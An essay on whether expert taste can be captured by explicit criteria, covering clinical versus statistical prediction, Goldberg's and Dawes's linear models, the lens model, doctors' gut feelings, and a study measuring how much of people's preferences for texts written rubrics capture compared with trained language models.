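The new term changes sign when the two poems are swapped, so one poem's advantage is always the other's disadvantage. We can treat a poem's *u* and *v* as its coordinates. If the three poems have equal scores θ and are evenly spaced around a circle, the term gives each poem an advantage over the next. If the circle's squared radius is 0.8, that advantage is 0.69, so each poem beats the next two-thirds of the time.

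This more flexible model needs three numbers for each item instead of one, so it requires more comparisons and can more easily fit noise in the data. It also predicts which poem wins each pair without identifying the best of the three, so a magazine with room for only one still has to draw lots or find another reason to choose.

### Whether a cycle is a mistake

Cycles in an editor's preferences pose a different problem from the one Sibley and Moore raise. Even when diction and subject interact, each story can have a definite value as a whole, and an editor who always prefers the higher value will never produce a cycle. Lasting cycles would be more serious, because no single scale of value could account for them. A rubric that adds up points can't reveal cycles, because its totals rank the stories consistently even when the editor's preferences don't.

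Cycles that disappear when an editor repeats the comparisons were harmless mistakes, and averaging deals with them. When cycles come from a panel's votes, each editor may still have a consistent scale, and the magazine has to decide whose taste it wants. Cycles that persist in one editor's choices are harder to interpret. The editor can look at all three choices together, which Tversky's participants could not do while they were choosing. If the editor then withdraws one, that choice was probably a mistake. If the editor stands by all three, and can explain that one poem wins on imagery and argument while another wins on sound and imagery, calling the cycle an error assumes that a single scale exists.

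Many cycles may matter little. GPT-4-Turbo's cycles were most common when it compared models of similar quality, and a magazine that swaps its ninth and tenth best submissions loses almost nothing. But works can also be close in overall quality because they are good in very different ways, as the three poems are. Printing A instead of C then makes a noticeable difference to readers, even if neither choice is better.

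The dissertation adviser's cycle disappears once we know where she was teaching. An editor's cycle may disappear too if the record includes what each choice was for, such as a comic issue or a gap left by a long essay. Recording this takes one more short answer per comparison, and the editor may not always know the reason.

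## Formulas fitted to experts, and the clinician's overall impression

Asking an editor to repeat a comparison shows whether a contradiction was only a slip, but few editors have time to judge everything twice. A formula has no such slips, because the same scores always produce the same total. Psychologists have long asked whether formulas could replace experts. They have mostly studied clinicians, such as doctors and clinical psychologists, because later events often show whether a clinician was right.

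### Clinicians against formulas

The American psychologist Paul Meehl started this debate in 1954 with his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes the two methods he compared. In the clinical method, a person considers the information informally, sometimes discusses it with colleagues, and reaches a conclusion. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation produces the prediction. Meehl found roughly 20 studies that compared the two, and the mechanical method was at least as accurate in every one.

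In 2000, Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 such studies. According to Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, at most 5% of them, or six studies, found the clinician's informal method more accurate. The other 95% may include ties, because Grove and Meehl describe mechanical methods as almost always "equal to or superior". The advantage also seems modest. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners and found statistical methods only somewhat more accurate.

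To build formulas of this kind, researchers usually need to know how earlier cases turned out. A magazine has sales figures but no record of which stories deserved to be printed. Somebody could instead fit a formula to its record of what the editor accepted and rejected.

### A formula fitted to the judge

A model of the judge is a formula fitted to an expert's past ratings and then used in the expert's place. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) explains how to build one. An expert rates a set of cases, each described by the same numerical cues, such as test scores. A regression finds the weights that best reproduce the expert's ratings. This doesn't require knowing which ratings were correct. The formula then rates each new case by the weighted sum of its cues.

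A formula fitted to an expert's ratings can be more accurate than the expert. Experts get bored, tired and distracted, so they rate the same case differently on different days. These random variations only make their ratings less accurate, and the formula leaves them out. It also leaves out anything the expert knows that a weighted sum can't express. The formula will do better than the expert if removing the random variations improves accuracy more than losing that knowledge reduces it.

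Goldberg tested this with data Meehl had collected from seven American hospitals and clinics. The 861 psychiatric patients all had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis and had taken the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire that yields 11 scores. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists used these scores to rate each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. The task seemed poorly suited to formulas because psychologists believed that the diagnosis depended on the pattern of the scores, which adding up single scores would miss. Sibley thought much the same about colours and curves.

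The table gives the correlation of each method with the patients' diagnoses, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

| Method | Correlation with diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Best weighted sum of the 11 scores | 0.46 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Formula fitted to that average rating | 0.33 |
| Typical formula fitted to one psychologist | 0.31 |
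| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |

Twenty-five of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated, although the average gain was only 0.03. When Goldberg fitted formulas to a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, the formulas still did better than the psychologists in 72% of comparisons.

The average of all 29 ratings did better than the typical formula, and fitting a formula to that average didn't improve on it. Averaging removes random variation too, which is probably why combining many judgments also worked for Benton and Gallacher's school essays. But averaging requires 29 psychologists to read every profile, whereas a formula needs no more ratings once one psychologist has rated enough cases to fit it.

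### Why crude weights do well

If these formulas succeed because they capture an expert's sense of what matters, the expert's weights should work better than arbitrary ones. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports a test of this. For each of several tasks, Dawes and his colleague Corrigan drew 10,000 sets of weights at random, fixing only the direction of each cue in advance so that better test scores, for example, always raised the prediction. They also tried weighting every cue equally, after converting the cues to a common scale.

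| What people predicted | Judges | Formula fitted to a judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of Illinois graduate students, judged by other Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
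| Teachers' later ratings of Oregon graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The figures are again correlations with the true outcome. Random weights did about as well as weights taken from the judges, and equal weights did better than both in every task. The fourth row is a little unfair to the admissions committee, because the 0.19 is based on only 23 students whom the committee had already admitted and leaves out the applicants it thought worst.

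Crude weights do well because formulas with different weights usually produce similar results, as long as the weights have the same signs. Suppose X and Y are two uncorrelated cues on a common scale. One formula, X + 2Y, gives Y twice the weight of X, and another, 2X + Y, does the reverse. Their totals still have a correlation of 0.80, which rises to 0.93 if the cues have a correlation of 0.5 with each other.

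Adding cues also makes up for the weakness of each one. Suppose there are *n* cues on a common scale, their average correlation with the outcome is *r*, and their average correlation with one another is *c*. The correlation of their plain sum with the outcome is then

*nr* / √(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*c*)

If four unrelated cues each correlate 0.3 with the outcome, their sum correlates 0.6 with it. If the cues also correlate 0.3 with one another, the sum's correlation drops to 0.44 because they partly repeat the same information, but this is still higher than the correlation for any single cue.

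Weights fitted to real outcomes do better than equal weights only when there is enough data. Dawes says this takes 15 to 20 cases per cue. The study of grades had nine students per cue (90 students and 10 cues), and fitted weights reached 0.57 on new cases, compared with 0.60 for equal weights. Goldberg's data had 78 patients per score, and fitted weights reached 0.46 on new cases, compared with 0.34 for equal weights. By Dawes's rule, an editor with a rubric of 20 criteria would need to supply 300 to 400 verdicts before fitting the weights was worthwhile.

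The ellipse experiment tested how well a plain sum works when features interact. The experimenters gave each ellipse scores *i*, *j* and *k* for its size, shape and shade of grey, and calculated its value as *ij* + *jk* + *ik*. Every term is an interaction, but an equally weighted sum of the three scores still had a correlation of 0.97 with the true values. The sum worked because raising any one score always raised the value. It would fail on the magazine's ornate comedies and plain tragedies, where the same diction helps or ruins a story depending on its genre.

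These results make the formulas more useful but less informative about how experts judge. If random weights predict as well as the expert's own, a formula that gives voice twice the weight of plot can predict an editor's verdicts without showing that the editor cares twice as much about voice. The psychologist Paul Hoffman called such formulas "paramorphic", meaning that they simulate a judge's verdicts without describing how the judge reaches them.

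### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik pictured cues as a lens between a judge and the thing judged. The judge can't see a patient's illness directly, only signs of it, and both the illness and the judgment are related to those signs. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, use an equation that splits an expert's accuracy into parts on this basis:

ra = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

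- **ra** is the expert's accuracy, measured as the correlation between the expert's judgments and the outcomes.
- **Re** is the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum of the cues that best predicts them. It is high when the world is easy to predict from the cues.
- **Rs** is the correlation between the expert's judgments and the weighted sum that best predicts those judgments. It is high when the expert follows a simple rule consistently.
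- **G** is the correlation between these two weighted sums, so it measures how closely the expert's weights match the right ones.
- **C** is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained.

The two square roots measure how much each formula leaves unexplained. C is positive if patients tend to be sicker than the best formula predicts when a doctor rates them sicker than the formula fitted to the doctor's judgments predicts. It therefore measures what the expert knows beyond the formula, which may be a pattern among the recorded cues or something about the patient that nobody recorded.

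Suppose Re and Rs are both 0.8, G is 0.9 and C is 0.1. Each square root is then 0.6, and the expert's accuracy is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.576 + 0.036 = 0.612

A formula fitted to the expert's judgments is perfectly consistent, so its Rs is 1 and its accuracy is G·Re, or 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The expert loses 0.144 by departing from the formula and gains only 0.036 from knowing things it leaves out. With the other numbers unchanged, the expert would do better than the formula only if C were above 0.4.

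In Goldberg's data, the typical psychologist had a G of 0.68, an Rs of 0.77 and a C of 0.08, and Re was 0.46. The psychologist would have needed a C of about 0.13 to match the formula. For the average rating of all 29 psychologists, Rs rose to 0.89 and C to 0.13. The average rating did slightly better than its formula because it was already so consistent that it needed a C of only 0.09 to match it.

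The rise in C also shows that a low value can understate what judges know, because the part of a judgment that the formula doesn't explain contains both knowledge and random variation. When Goldberg averaged the ratings, much of the variation cancelled out, revealing more of the psychologists' shared knowledge.

Rs has a similar ambiguity. Karelaia and Hogarth call it consistency, but an expert who follows a rule perfectly can still have a low Rs if the rule isn't a weighted sum. Suppose stories succeed exactly when their diction suits their subject, an editor accepts exactly those stories, and the four combinations of diction and subject are equally common. No weighted sum of diction and subject predicts either the editor's verdicts or the stories' success, so Re and Rs are both zero, while C and the editor's accuracy are both 1. A formula that adds separate scores for diction and subject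 would capture none of the editor's knowledge.

### How much experts know beyond the formula

Karelaia and Hogarth collected these numbers for 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgments. On average, people's judgments correlated 0.55 with the outcomes, and formulas fitted to those judgments would have correlated 0.64. The mean of C was 0.05, which suggests that people know very little that a weighted sum can't express.

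That average says little about experts, however. Most of the tasks were laboratory experiments with novices, often with only two or three cues. Many papers didn't report C, and Karelaia and Hogarth then assumed that it was zero. This was reasonable for artificial tasks whose designers had left nothing extra to know, but it pulls the average down. The picture changes when the tasks are divided by the judges' experience:

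| Judges | C | Accuracy | Lead of the fitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Some training | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Experts | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.01 |

The experts weren't more accurate than the novices, perhaps because their 27 tasks were less predictable. But they knew more that a weighted sum couldn't express, and the formulas fitted to their judgments beat them by only 0.01. Even that may be an overestimate. Karelaia and Hogarth warn that only new cases can really test such formulas, and in Goldberg's data the formulas' average lead shrank from 0.03 to 0.02 on new cases. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, say that earlier meta-analyses did not properly correct for features of study design, so small differences between these averages deserve little weight.

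How the judges got their information also matters. In most experiments, the researcher gave them a sheet of numbers. In 40 tasks, the judges had to work out the cues for themselves, and often had to decide what to look for. C was 0.13 in those tasks, compared with 0.03 in the others, and the formula's lead was 0.05, compared with 0.10. An editor reading a manuscript is in the same position as the judges in those 40 tasks, since nobody has scored the manuscript's voice in advance.

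The editor's judgments have no independent outcome to compare them with, so nobody can calculate ra, G or C for them. But Rs needs only the editor's own verdicts, and repeated verdicts can show whether the formula misses a consistent part of the editor's taste. Suppose the editor rates the same stories twice, months apart, and the two sets of ratings have a correlation of 0.81. If the random part of each rating is independent of everything else, no method can predict a single set with a correlation above √0.81, or 0.9. Consistent taste then accounts for 81% of the variation in the ratings, and a formula with a correlation of 0.8 explains 64%, so the formula misses the remaining 17%.

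If the two sets of ratings correlate at only 0.64, the limit is 0.8, and the same formula has captured everything consistent in them. For many kinds of clinical judgment, Goldberg reports, a weighted sum predicts judges about as well as their own reliability allows, although few of those judges would have described their work as adding up scores.

### Who chooses the cues

One objection to all of these comparisons is that experts do much of the formula's work. Someone has to decide that a fast pulse matters and whether it should raise or lower the score, and someone has to notice that a story's voice is flat before a rubric can count it. Dawes agrees. He and Corrigan had written in their earlier paper that the trick is to pick the right variables and then add them up, and he holds that people are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it.

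His best example is Hillel Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Expert doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients, scored several features and then rated the overall severity of the disease. All of the patients later died. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients survived, but a formula that combined the doctors' scores for the separate features did predict survival. The doctors saw things in the tissue that an untrained person would have missed, but lost that information when they combined it into an overall rating. The comparison favored the formula, however, because Einhorn fitted it to survival, whereas the doctors were rating severity.

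How people code the cues can even reverse a result. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to judge from five financial ratios which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average, the officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and formulas fitted to their judgments classified 72% correctly. This was the only published case Dawes knew of in which the experts did better than the formulas. Goldberg then noticed that many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions. When he rescaled them and fitted the formulas again, 72% of the formulas did better than the officers they imitated. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone did even better, classifying 80% of the firms correctly.

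Separating the cues from the weights can also help people who disagree about values. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet, and their opponents argued that it would cause worse injuries. Both sides had asked ballistics experts which bullet was best. Hammond and Adelman instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and had the ballistics experts rate each bullet for its power to stop an attacker, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the three equally. The winning bullet was better on all three than the one the police were using, and the city council accepted it. The weights mattered less than they might have, because all but eight of the bullets were plainly inferior to another one, and any sensible weighting would have picked one of those eight.

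### The rare exception

Experts also notice facts that no formula includes. Meehl's example was a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema. Someone who learns that the man has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Adding a cue for broken legs would be absurd, because they are too rare for any set of past cases to contain enough of them to fit a weight.

Experts who are allowed to overrule a formula tend to find exceptions like the broken leg too often. Suppose a formula gives the right yes-or-no answer in 80 cases out of 100, and an expert reverses ten of its answers. The reversals raise the number of right answers only if the formula was wrong in more than five of those ten. Since it is wrong in only a fifth of all cases, the expert has to be good at finding the ones where it fails. A broken leg is clearly a good enough reason to reverse the formula's answer, but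 a vague feeling that this patient is different may not be.

Dawes describes several reasons why people overrate their exceptions to a formula. They remember the person with a modest test score who went on to earn a doctorate, and forget the many who did as the formula predicted. Goldberg's formula for telling psychosis from neurosis was more accurate than any clinician tested against it, but a hospital in Ann Arbor that tried it gave it up because it made obvious errors. Clinicians can make more mistakes than a formula, but theirs are usually less embarrassing, because a formula may miss something that anyone in the room would see.

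### Doctors who see the patient

Gestalt, the clinician's overall impression, does better in studies where doctors examine real patients. Ann Van den Bruel and colleagues (2012), in *Clinicians' Gut Feeling About Serious Infections in Children*, studied children whom Belgian doctors saw outside hospital. The doctors recorded how ill each child seemed on clinical assessment and whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong. Among children whose illness they assessed as not severe, a serious infection was much more likely when the doctor had a gut feeling. Acting on that feeling would have caught some of the few serious infections that the assessment missed, but would also have raised a larger number of false alarms.

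Specific signs partly explained the doctors' gut feelings, which were more common when a child was drowsy or didn't laugh, when the breathing was abnormal, and when the parents said that this illness was unlike earlier ones. Someone could turn these signs into questions on a form, but a doctor would still have to decide whether a quiet child is drowsy or only shy, and only parents who have nursed the child through earlier illnesses can compare this one with them.

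The results for clots in the lung are similar. Andrea Penaloza and colleagues (2013) studied 1,038 patients in France and Belgium, comparing doctors' impressions with the Wells score and with the revised Geneva score, which uses only objective items. The impressions were better than either score at distinguishing patients who had a clot from those who didn't. The doctors' advantage is less clear in the systematic review of such comparisons, where the Wells score usually missed about the same proportion of clots as the doctors did.

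These findings conflict with Meehl's less than they seem to. Dawes limits his claim to contests in which the clinician and the formula have "the same codable input variables". Goldberg's psychologists saw 11 numbers and never met a patient. An emergency doctor sees how a patient breathes, hears how the pain began and knows what the patient looked like an hour ago, while the score uses only a handful of items. A doctor who beats the score may simply have more information, and may be no better than Goldberg's psychologists at combining it. Someone could test this by having doctors write down what they noticed and fitting a formula to those notes.

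The reason doctors do well matters for an attempt to rebuild their judgment from short answers, though it matters less than the result to someone choosing between a doctor and a score today. If doctors do well because they see more, a longer list of questions might do as well, as long as somebody at the bedside answers it. But adding questions won't help if the advantage comes from how doctors combine what they see.

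### An intuition as one item in a rule

The Wells score for clots in the lung combines a formula with the doctor's overall impression, which is one of its seven items. If the doctor judges a clot in the lung to be at least as likely as any other diagnosis, that adds 3 points. Signs of a clot in the leg also add 3 points. A fast pulse, recent surgery or immobility, and an earlier clot add 1.5 points each, and coughing up blood and cancer add 1 point each. In the two-level version of the score, a clot in the lung is classed as "likely" if the total is above 4.

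A patient with a fast pulse and none of the other signs scores 1.5 if the doctor thinks something else is more likely and 4.5 if the doctor suspects a clot, so the doctor's opinion determines the category. But that opinion can't raise the score above 4 without at least one other sign. A patient who has signs of a clot in the leg and has had a clot before already scores 4.5, so the doctor's opinion doesn't change the category. The score gives the intuition a fixed weight, which is roughly what Dawes recommends for any other cue.

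The doctor's impression enters both the Wells score and gestalt, so it is hard to say what a comparison between them measures. When the score does as well as the doctor, part of its success may come from the doctor's own judgment. If someone with little experience fills in the score, the 3-point item looks the same on the form but may be little better than a guess.

The YEARS rule also includes a question about the doctor's opinion. A yes only lowers the D-dimer level below which a clot is ruled out, so it makes the rule more cautious but doesn't settle the result. A rule can include a question like this, which no list of signs could answer, because the blood test limits the harm if the doctor is wrong.

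An editor could use a rubric in the same way, scoring "I want to print this" alongside plot and voice. The rubric would then no longer be evidence that explicit criteria can replace taste. But it would let the editor's enthusiasm count in a story's favour without letting a passing mood alone decide the outcome.

### When an intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, while Gary Klein studied how people such as fire commanders make good decisions in seconds without comparing options. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they set out to find where they disagreed, but they agreed on most points. They concluded that an intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The situation must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the person must have had a real chance to learn those cues through practice and feedback. They also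 concluded that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, because people can feel just as sure when neither condition holds.

Chick sexers meet both conditions about as well as anyone can. A chick's sex shows in the bead, and trainees sorted large numbers of birds while experts corrected them. Family doctors see serious infections too rarely to learn from them this way. But they see many children with ordinary illnesses, so they get plenty of practice recognising what is normal, and a gut feeling may be a response to something that doesn't fit. This would also explain why the French doctors in the study by Barais and colleagues mentioned sudden changes and the absence of other explanations.

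Feedback may need to contain more than the outcome. Karelaia and Hogarth compared experiments in which people practised a judgment, and found no evidence that telling people the right answers improved their performance. People did learn more when told how the cues related to the outcome. The sheet that taught novices to recognise round and flat beads gave them this kind of information. But the experiments averaged only about 100 practice trials, while a professional sexes a thousand chicks in an hour, so the results don't rule out that experts learn from outcomes over several years.

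People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience when their judgment affects the outcome. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who thinks certain customers tip badly, serves them carelessly and gets a small tip. Admissions officers see how the students they admitted turned out, but the good results may be due to the teaching. Similarly, the stories an editor likes get careful editing and a place at the front of the magazine, while those the editor rejects may never find readers. An editor with poor judgment could therefore have thirty years of apparent successes.

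A scientist choosing between research ideas may also have to wait decades for the results, and by then has forgotten why one idea seemed better. Kahneman and Klein's conditions imply that a scientist's sense of whether an experiment will work next month deserves more trust than their sense of which field will matter in twenty years. Dawes suggests keeping written records of predictions so that failures are as easy to recall as successes. A scientist or editor could do this by writing one line per decision before anyone else has seen the work.

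## Written criteria against models trained on examples

A magazine that keeps a record of its decisions can also use that record to measure how much of its taste fits into written criteria. The articulability gap is how much better a model trained on the stories predicts those decisions than a model that sees only the stories' scores on the criteria. Spangher and colleagues measured this gap in seven domains: computer code, mathematics, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour.

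### The preferences and the three models

The CreativePreferences dataset has 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgments, all made for purposes other than the study. The judgments come from gatekeepers, such as conferences that accept or reject papers, from curators who pick a few winners from a pool, and from communities that vote. About 219 million are reactions to news outlets' tweets, and another 76 million are upvotes for jokes. Only 16 million are individually recorded decisions, reviews or votes. Each of the 42 tasks reduces the judgments to a yes or no for each text, such as whether a story's upvotes passed a threshold.

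Spangher and colleagues built three models for each task. The first uses only what computer programs can measure, such as the length of a text or whether a software change makes a failing test pass. The second adds criteria stated in words, such as whether a story deliberately contrasts its images and tones. A language model reads the full text to judge each criterion. The third, which they call the full model, is a version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model. It learns directly from the texts and the recorded preferences, usually with the criterion scores as extra input.

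They score a model by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen winner above a randomly chosen loser, so tossing a coin scores 0.5. For upvotes on stories that Reddit users wrote to prompts, the programs reached 0.609, the programs and criteria together 0.665, and the full model 0.792. The share of predictable preference that can be put into words is then

(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 57%

The remaining 43% is the articulability gap.

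### Searching for criteria

A gap like this means little if somebody chose bad criteria. Spangher and colleagues drew on 53,413 criteria that people had written in online rubrics, professional guidance and community rules, and used four automatic methods to find more. In one method, they showed a language model some texts with their outcomes and prompted it for criteria that would tell them apart, then prompted it again with the texts that the current criteria got wrong. In another, they trained a network to find recurring features in the texts, kept those that best predicted the outcome, and prompted a language model to describe what the texts with each feature had in common. Biederman and Shiffrar did much the same with the circled chick pictures.

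To estimate what the search had missed, they borrowed a method called capture-recapture from ecology. An ecologist catches some fish, marks them, releases them and fishes again. If most of the second catch is already marked, few fish have escaped notice. In the search for criteria, let μ be the share of the last round's proposals that no earlier round had produced, and G the accuracy gained in that round. The criteria still missing should then add at most about

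G × μ / (1 − μ)

If the last round added 0.01 and 40% of its proposals were new, the missing criteria could add about 0.007. The formula assumes that the most useful criteria are usually found first. Spangher and colleagues checked it by cutting seven searches short at 30 points, and the later gains always stayed within the estimate.

For the Reddit stories, increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised accuracy from 0.607 to 0.665, and the curve appears to level off at 0.668. The search for criteria was less complete on other tasks. Spangher and colleagues estimate how much the missing criteria would add for only ten tasks, and they consider the remaining gain unresolved for five of them because the estimate is above 0.05. For predicting which press releases journalists pick up, missing criteria might add 0.130, while the gap is only 0.025.

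The capture-recapture estimate also leaves out any criterion that an experienced editor would name but none of the automatic methods could produce. No expert wrote a rubric for this study, so the results show only the limits of criteria that a machine can find or collect. An editor working with a patient interviewer might do better.

### Results in each domain

Spangher and colleagues report that people could articulate at least 85% of predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. These figures match the medians of the tasks in each domain. The medians in the table are recalculated from the published accuracies for the 28 tasks that have results for every model, with shares above 100% counted as 100%.

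| Domain | Tasks | Median share captured by criteria and programs | Lowest task | Highest task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 5 | 92% | 72% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 4 | 91% | 74% | 95% |
| Journalism | 4 | 88% | 68% | 95% |
| Law | 2 | 86% | 85% | 88% |
| Humour | 5 | 85% | 68% | 96% |
| Fiction | 5 | 66% | 27% | 100% |
| Academic papers | 3 | 61% | 58% | 64% |

Results varied widely around the median within a domain. Criteria captured 92% of what the full model could predict about votes on programming answers, but only 72% of what it could predict about whether a project's maintainers would accept a proposed code change. The figure for law is based on two tasks about public comments on proposed American regulations. Spangher and colleagues withdrew a third task, on patents, after finding that the data revealed the answers.

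Humour ranks highest in the lower group, which explains how the same paper can also call it highly articulable. Programs alone captured only 30% of predictable preference in humour, so a language model can recognise much of what makes a joke popular that simpler programs can't. One of the best criteria for jokes was misdirection followed by a reveal, which is a real comic technique. Another was "virality/shareability", but asking whether people will share a joke is close to asking whether they will like it. Like the Wells item about the most likely diagnosis, it puts much of the overall verdict into one short question.

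Jokes may also be easier because they are short. Among six tasks based on community votes, the gap was larger for longer texts, which ranged from jokes of about fifteen words to stories of about six hundred. But six tasks are too few to separate the effect of length from the other differences between jokes and stories.

The 27% in fiction comes from predicting which posts moderators removed from four Reddit forums, a task that has little to do with fiction, though most of the forums discuss books or television. The forums have different rules, and one set of criteria for all four reached only 0.61. Criteria fitted to the book forum alone reached 0.84. Without this task, the median for fiction rises from 66% to 75%.

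The 100% figure for fiction is just as misleading. The task is to predict which 50 very short stories a guest editor chose from a longlist as the year's best, which is the closest the study comes to a magazine editor's work. The criteria predicted these choices with an accuracy of 0.605 and the full model with 0.593. The accuracies are similar because neither model could predict much, and both lack whatever else guided the editor's choices.

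Peer review allows a better comparison, because each paper has several reviewers. Spangher and colleagues found that the average recommendation of half the reviewers predicted a conference's decision with an accuracy of 0.881, compared with 0.777 for the full model and 0.668 for the criteria. The criteria therefore captured 44% of what was predictable when measured against the reviewers, and 61% when measured against the full model. The comparison favours the reviewers, since their recommendations influence the decision. The reviewers probably also saw more of each paper than the models did, because the study's appendix refers to the conference texts as abstracts.

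### What else the gap could contain

Spangher and colleagues treat tacit knowledge as a possible explanation for the gap that remains after they test other explanations, but they say they have not shown that it is the cause.

The full model may have learned to predict popularity from features unrelated to quality. For instance, the first answer to a question has more time to collect votes. For 13 tasks, Spangher and colleagues listed such features and subtracted from the full model's scores the part these features could predict. With 70 features removed, the model's accuracy on the Reddit stories fell from 0.792 to 0.737, still well above the criteria's 0.665. But the full model stayed ahead of the criteria in only three of the 13 tasks, and in one of those the difference was within the noise. On conference decisions, its accuracy fell to 0.654, slightly below that of the criteria.

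They consider this test too harsh, since a longer story may be better partly because it is longer, and removing the effect of length then removes some quality too. The objection is fair, but it leaves the size of the gap uncertain in most tasks. The evidence that readers share an unstated taste is much stronger for stories than for conference decisions.

Two people also looked for common features in the texts that scored highly under the full model but not under the criteria. Many of the texts were clearly written or contained a twist, and others were novel. The readers could recognise these qualities but often struggled to describe them further. Novelty is hard to judge from the text alone, because it depends on what else people have written.

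Spangher and colleagues tested this by also giving the criteria model the outcomes of the training texts most similar to each text it judged. In predicting which papers get cited most, this raised accuracy from 0.627 to 0.746 and closed 46% of the gap. It closed 12% of the gap for the Reddit stories and none for jokes. Much of the gap for citations may therefore reflect knowledge of the field that anyone could write down, such as which topics are popular this year.

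The gap was largest for community votes and smallest for the choices of expert curators. It also tended to grow with the number of people involved in a judgment (a correlation of 0.46), which Spangher and colleagues say fits Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge. But votes and citations also measure attention, and most of the tasks in which attention matters are judged by crowds. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the number of judges depends mostly on the kind of task.

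The size of the gap also depends on the models. In two tasks, each doubling of the training data raised the full model's accuracy by about 0.03, with no sign of levelling off. After Spangher and colleagues accounted for the criteria and the irrelevant features, gains of only 0.013 and 0.006 remained at full size. Better judges would raise the accuracy of the criteria. Spangher and colleagues estimate, by extrapolating from the models they tested, that an ideal judge would add at most 0.031 and ideal wording at most 0.05. A much stronger model could still close some of the gap if it recognised twists and novelty that these judges missed.

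### Choosing by the stated criteria

Spangher and colleagues next tested how well the criteria work for choosing between texts. They took groups of texts from which people had already picked winners, such as several answers to one question, and had each model pick one text from each group. The full model picked a winner more often than the criteria model in 13 of 16 tasks. The difference was 6 percentage points for the Reddit stories and 17 for citations. When the two models picked different stories, the full model's pick was the readers' choice about 1.5 times as often as the criteria model's.

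Written criteria can predict almost as accurately as a trained model and still be risky to choose by. For mathematical answers, the accuracy gap was smaller for predicting which answer the asker accepts than for predicting votes, but choosing by criteria led to a larger loss. An accuracy score averages over many pairs, including easy ones, while a choice often depends on a few close candidates.

In the second experiment, Spangher and colleagues mixed texts by people with texts by language models. Each prompt had 18 machine-written responses, from three models under six sets of instructions. On average, the full model's favourite ranked around the 70th percentile of the criteria model's list, while the criteria model's favourite ranked only around the 60th percentile of the full model's. They conclude that emphasising stated criteria loses unstated preference, and that the reverse happens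 to a lesser extent. They compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people try to maximise it.

The asymmetry is weaker evidence than it seems. As they point out, the full model has access to most of what the criteria measure, but the criteria model has no access to what only the full model has learned. For that reason alone, the full model's favourites should do fairly well on the criteria. Also, no readers compared the two sets of favourites. The experiment with existing texts is therefore better evidence that the criteria miss something people want.

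Across 7,236 machine-written stories, the criteria model favoured escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the full model favoured rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. Rhythm was already among the most useful written criteria. If the full model predicts readers' preferences accurately, the judge measured only part of what readers value in rhythm, even with a written criterion for it. Explaining the criterion further might not help, as with Ryle's student.

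### Whether the trouble is separate scoring

Zou and Xu (2026), in *Creative Quality Alignment*, blame the structure of rubrics, arguing that scoring each dimension separately and adding up the results assumes that the dimensions are independent. In fiction, they say, a character's psychology shapes the causal logic of the plot, which constrains the tone, and the tone defines how the theme comes across. Any weighted sum leaves out these connections. They compare this to trying to infer how two quantities vary together from only how each varies alone.

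The magazine's ornate comedies support this for weighted sums, but a rule about combinations can still use separate scores for diction and subject. The comparison with separate quantities would fit only if the magazine could no longer tell which diction score and which subject score belonged to the same story.

Spangher and colleagues tested whether combining the scores differently would improve the predictions. Decision trees, neural networks and formulas with interaction terms for pairs of criteria all failed to do so. When they used the criteria to predict the full model's score for each text, the rank correlation was only 0.56. In their data, the gap therefore exists mainly because the full model uses something the criteria don't measure, and interactions between the criteria explain little of it.

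A second argument by Zou and Xu fits these results better. A rubric's dimensions are fixed in advance, and a good new work may succeed in a way nobody anticipated. A magazine can add a criterion after such a story appears, but the old rubric will already have undervalued that story.

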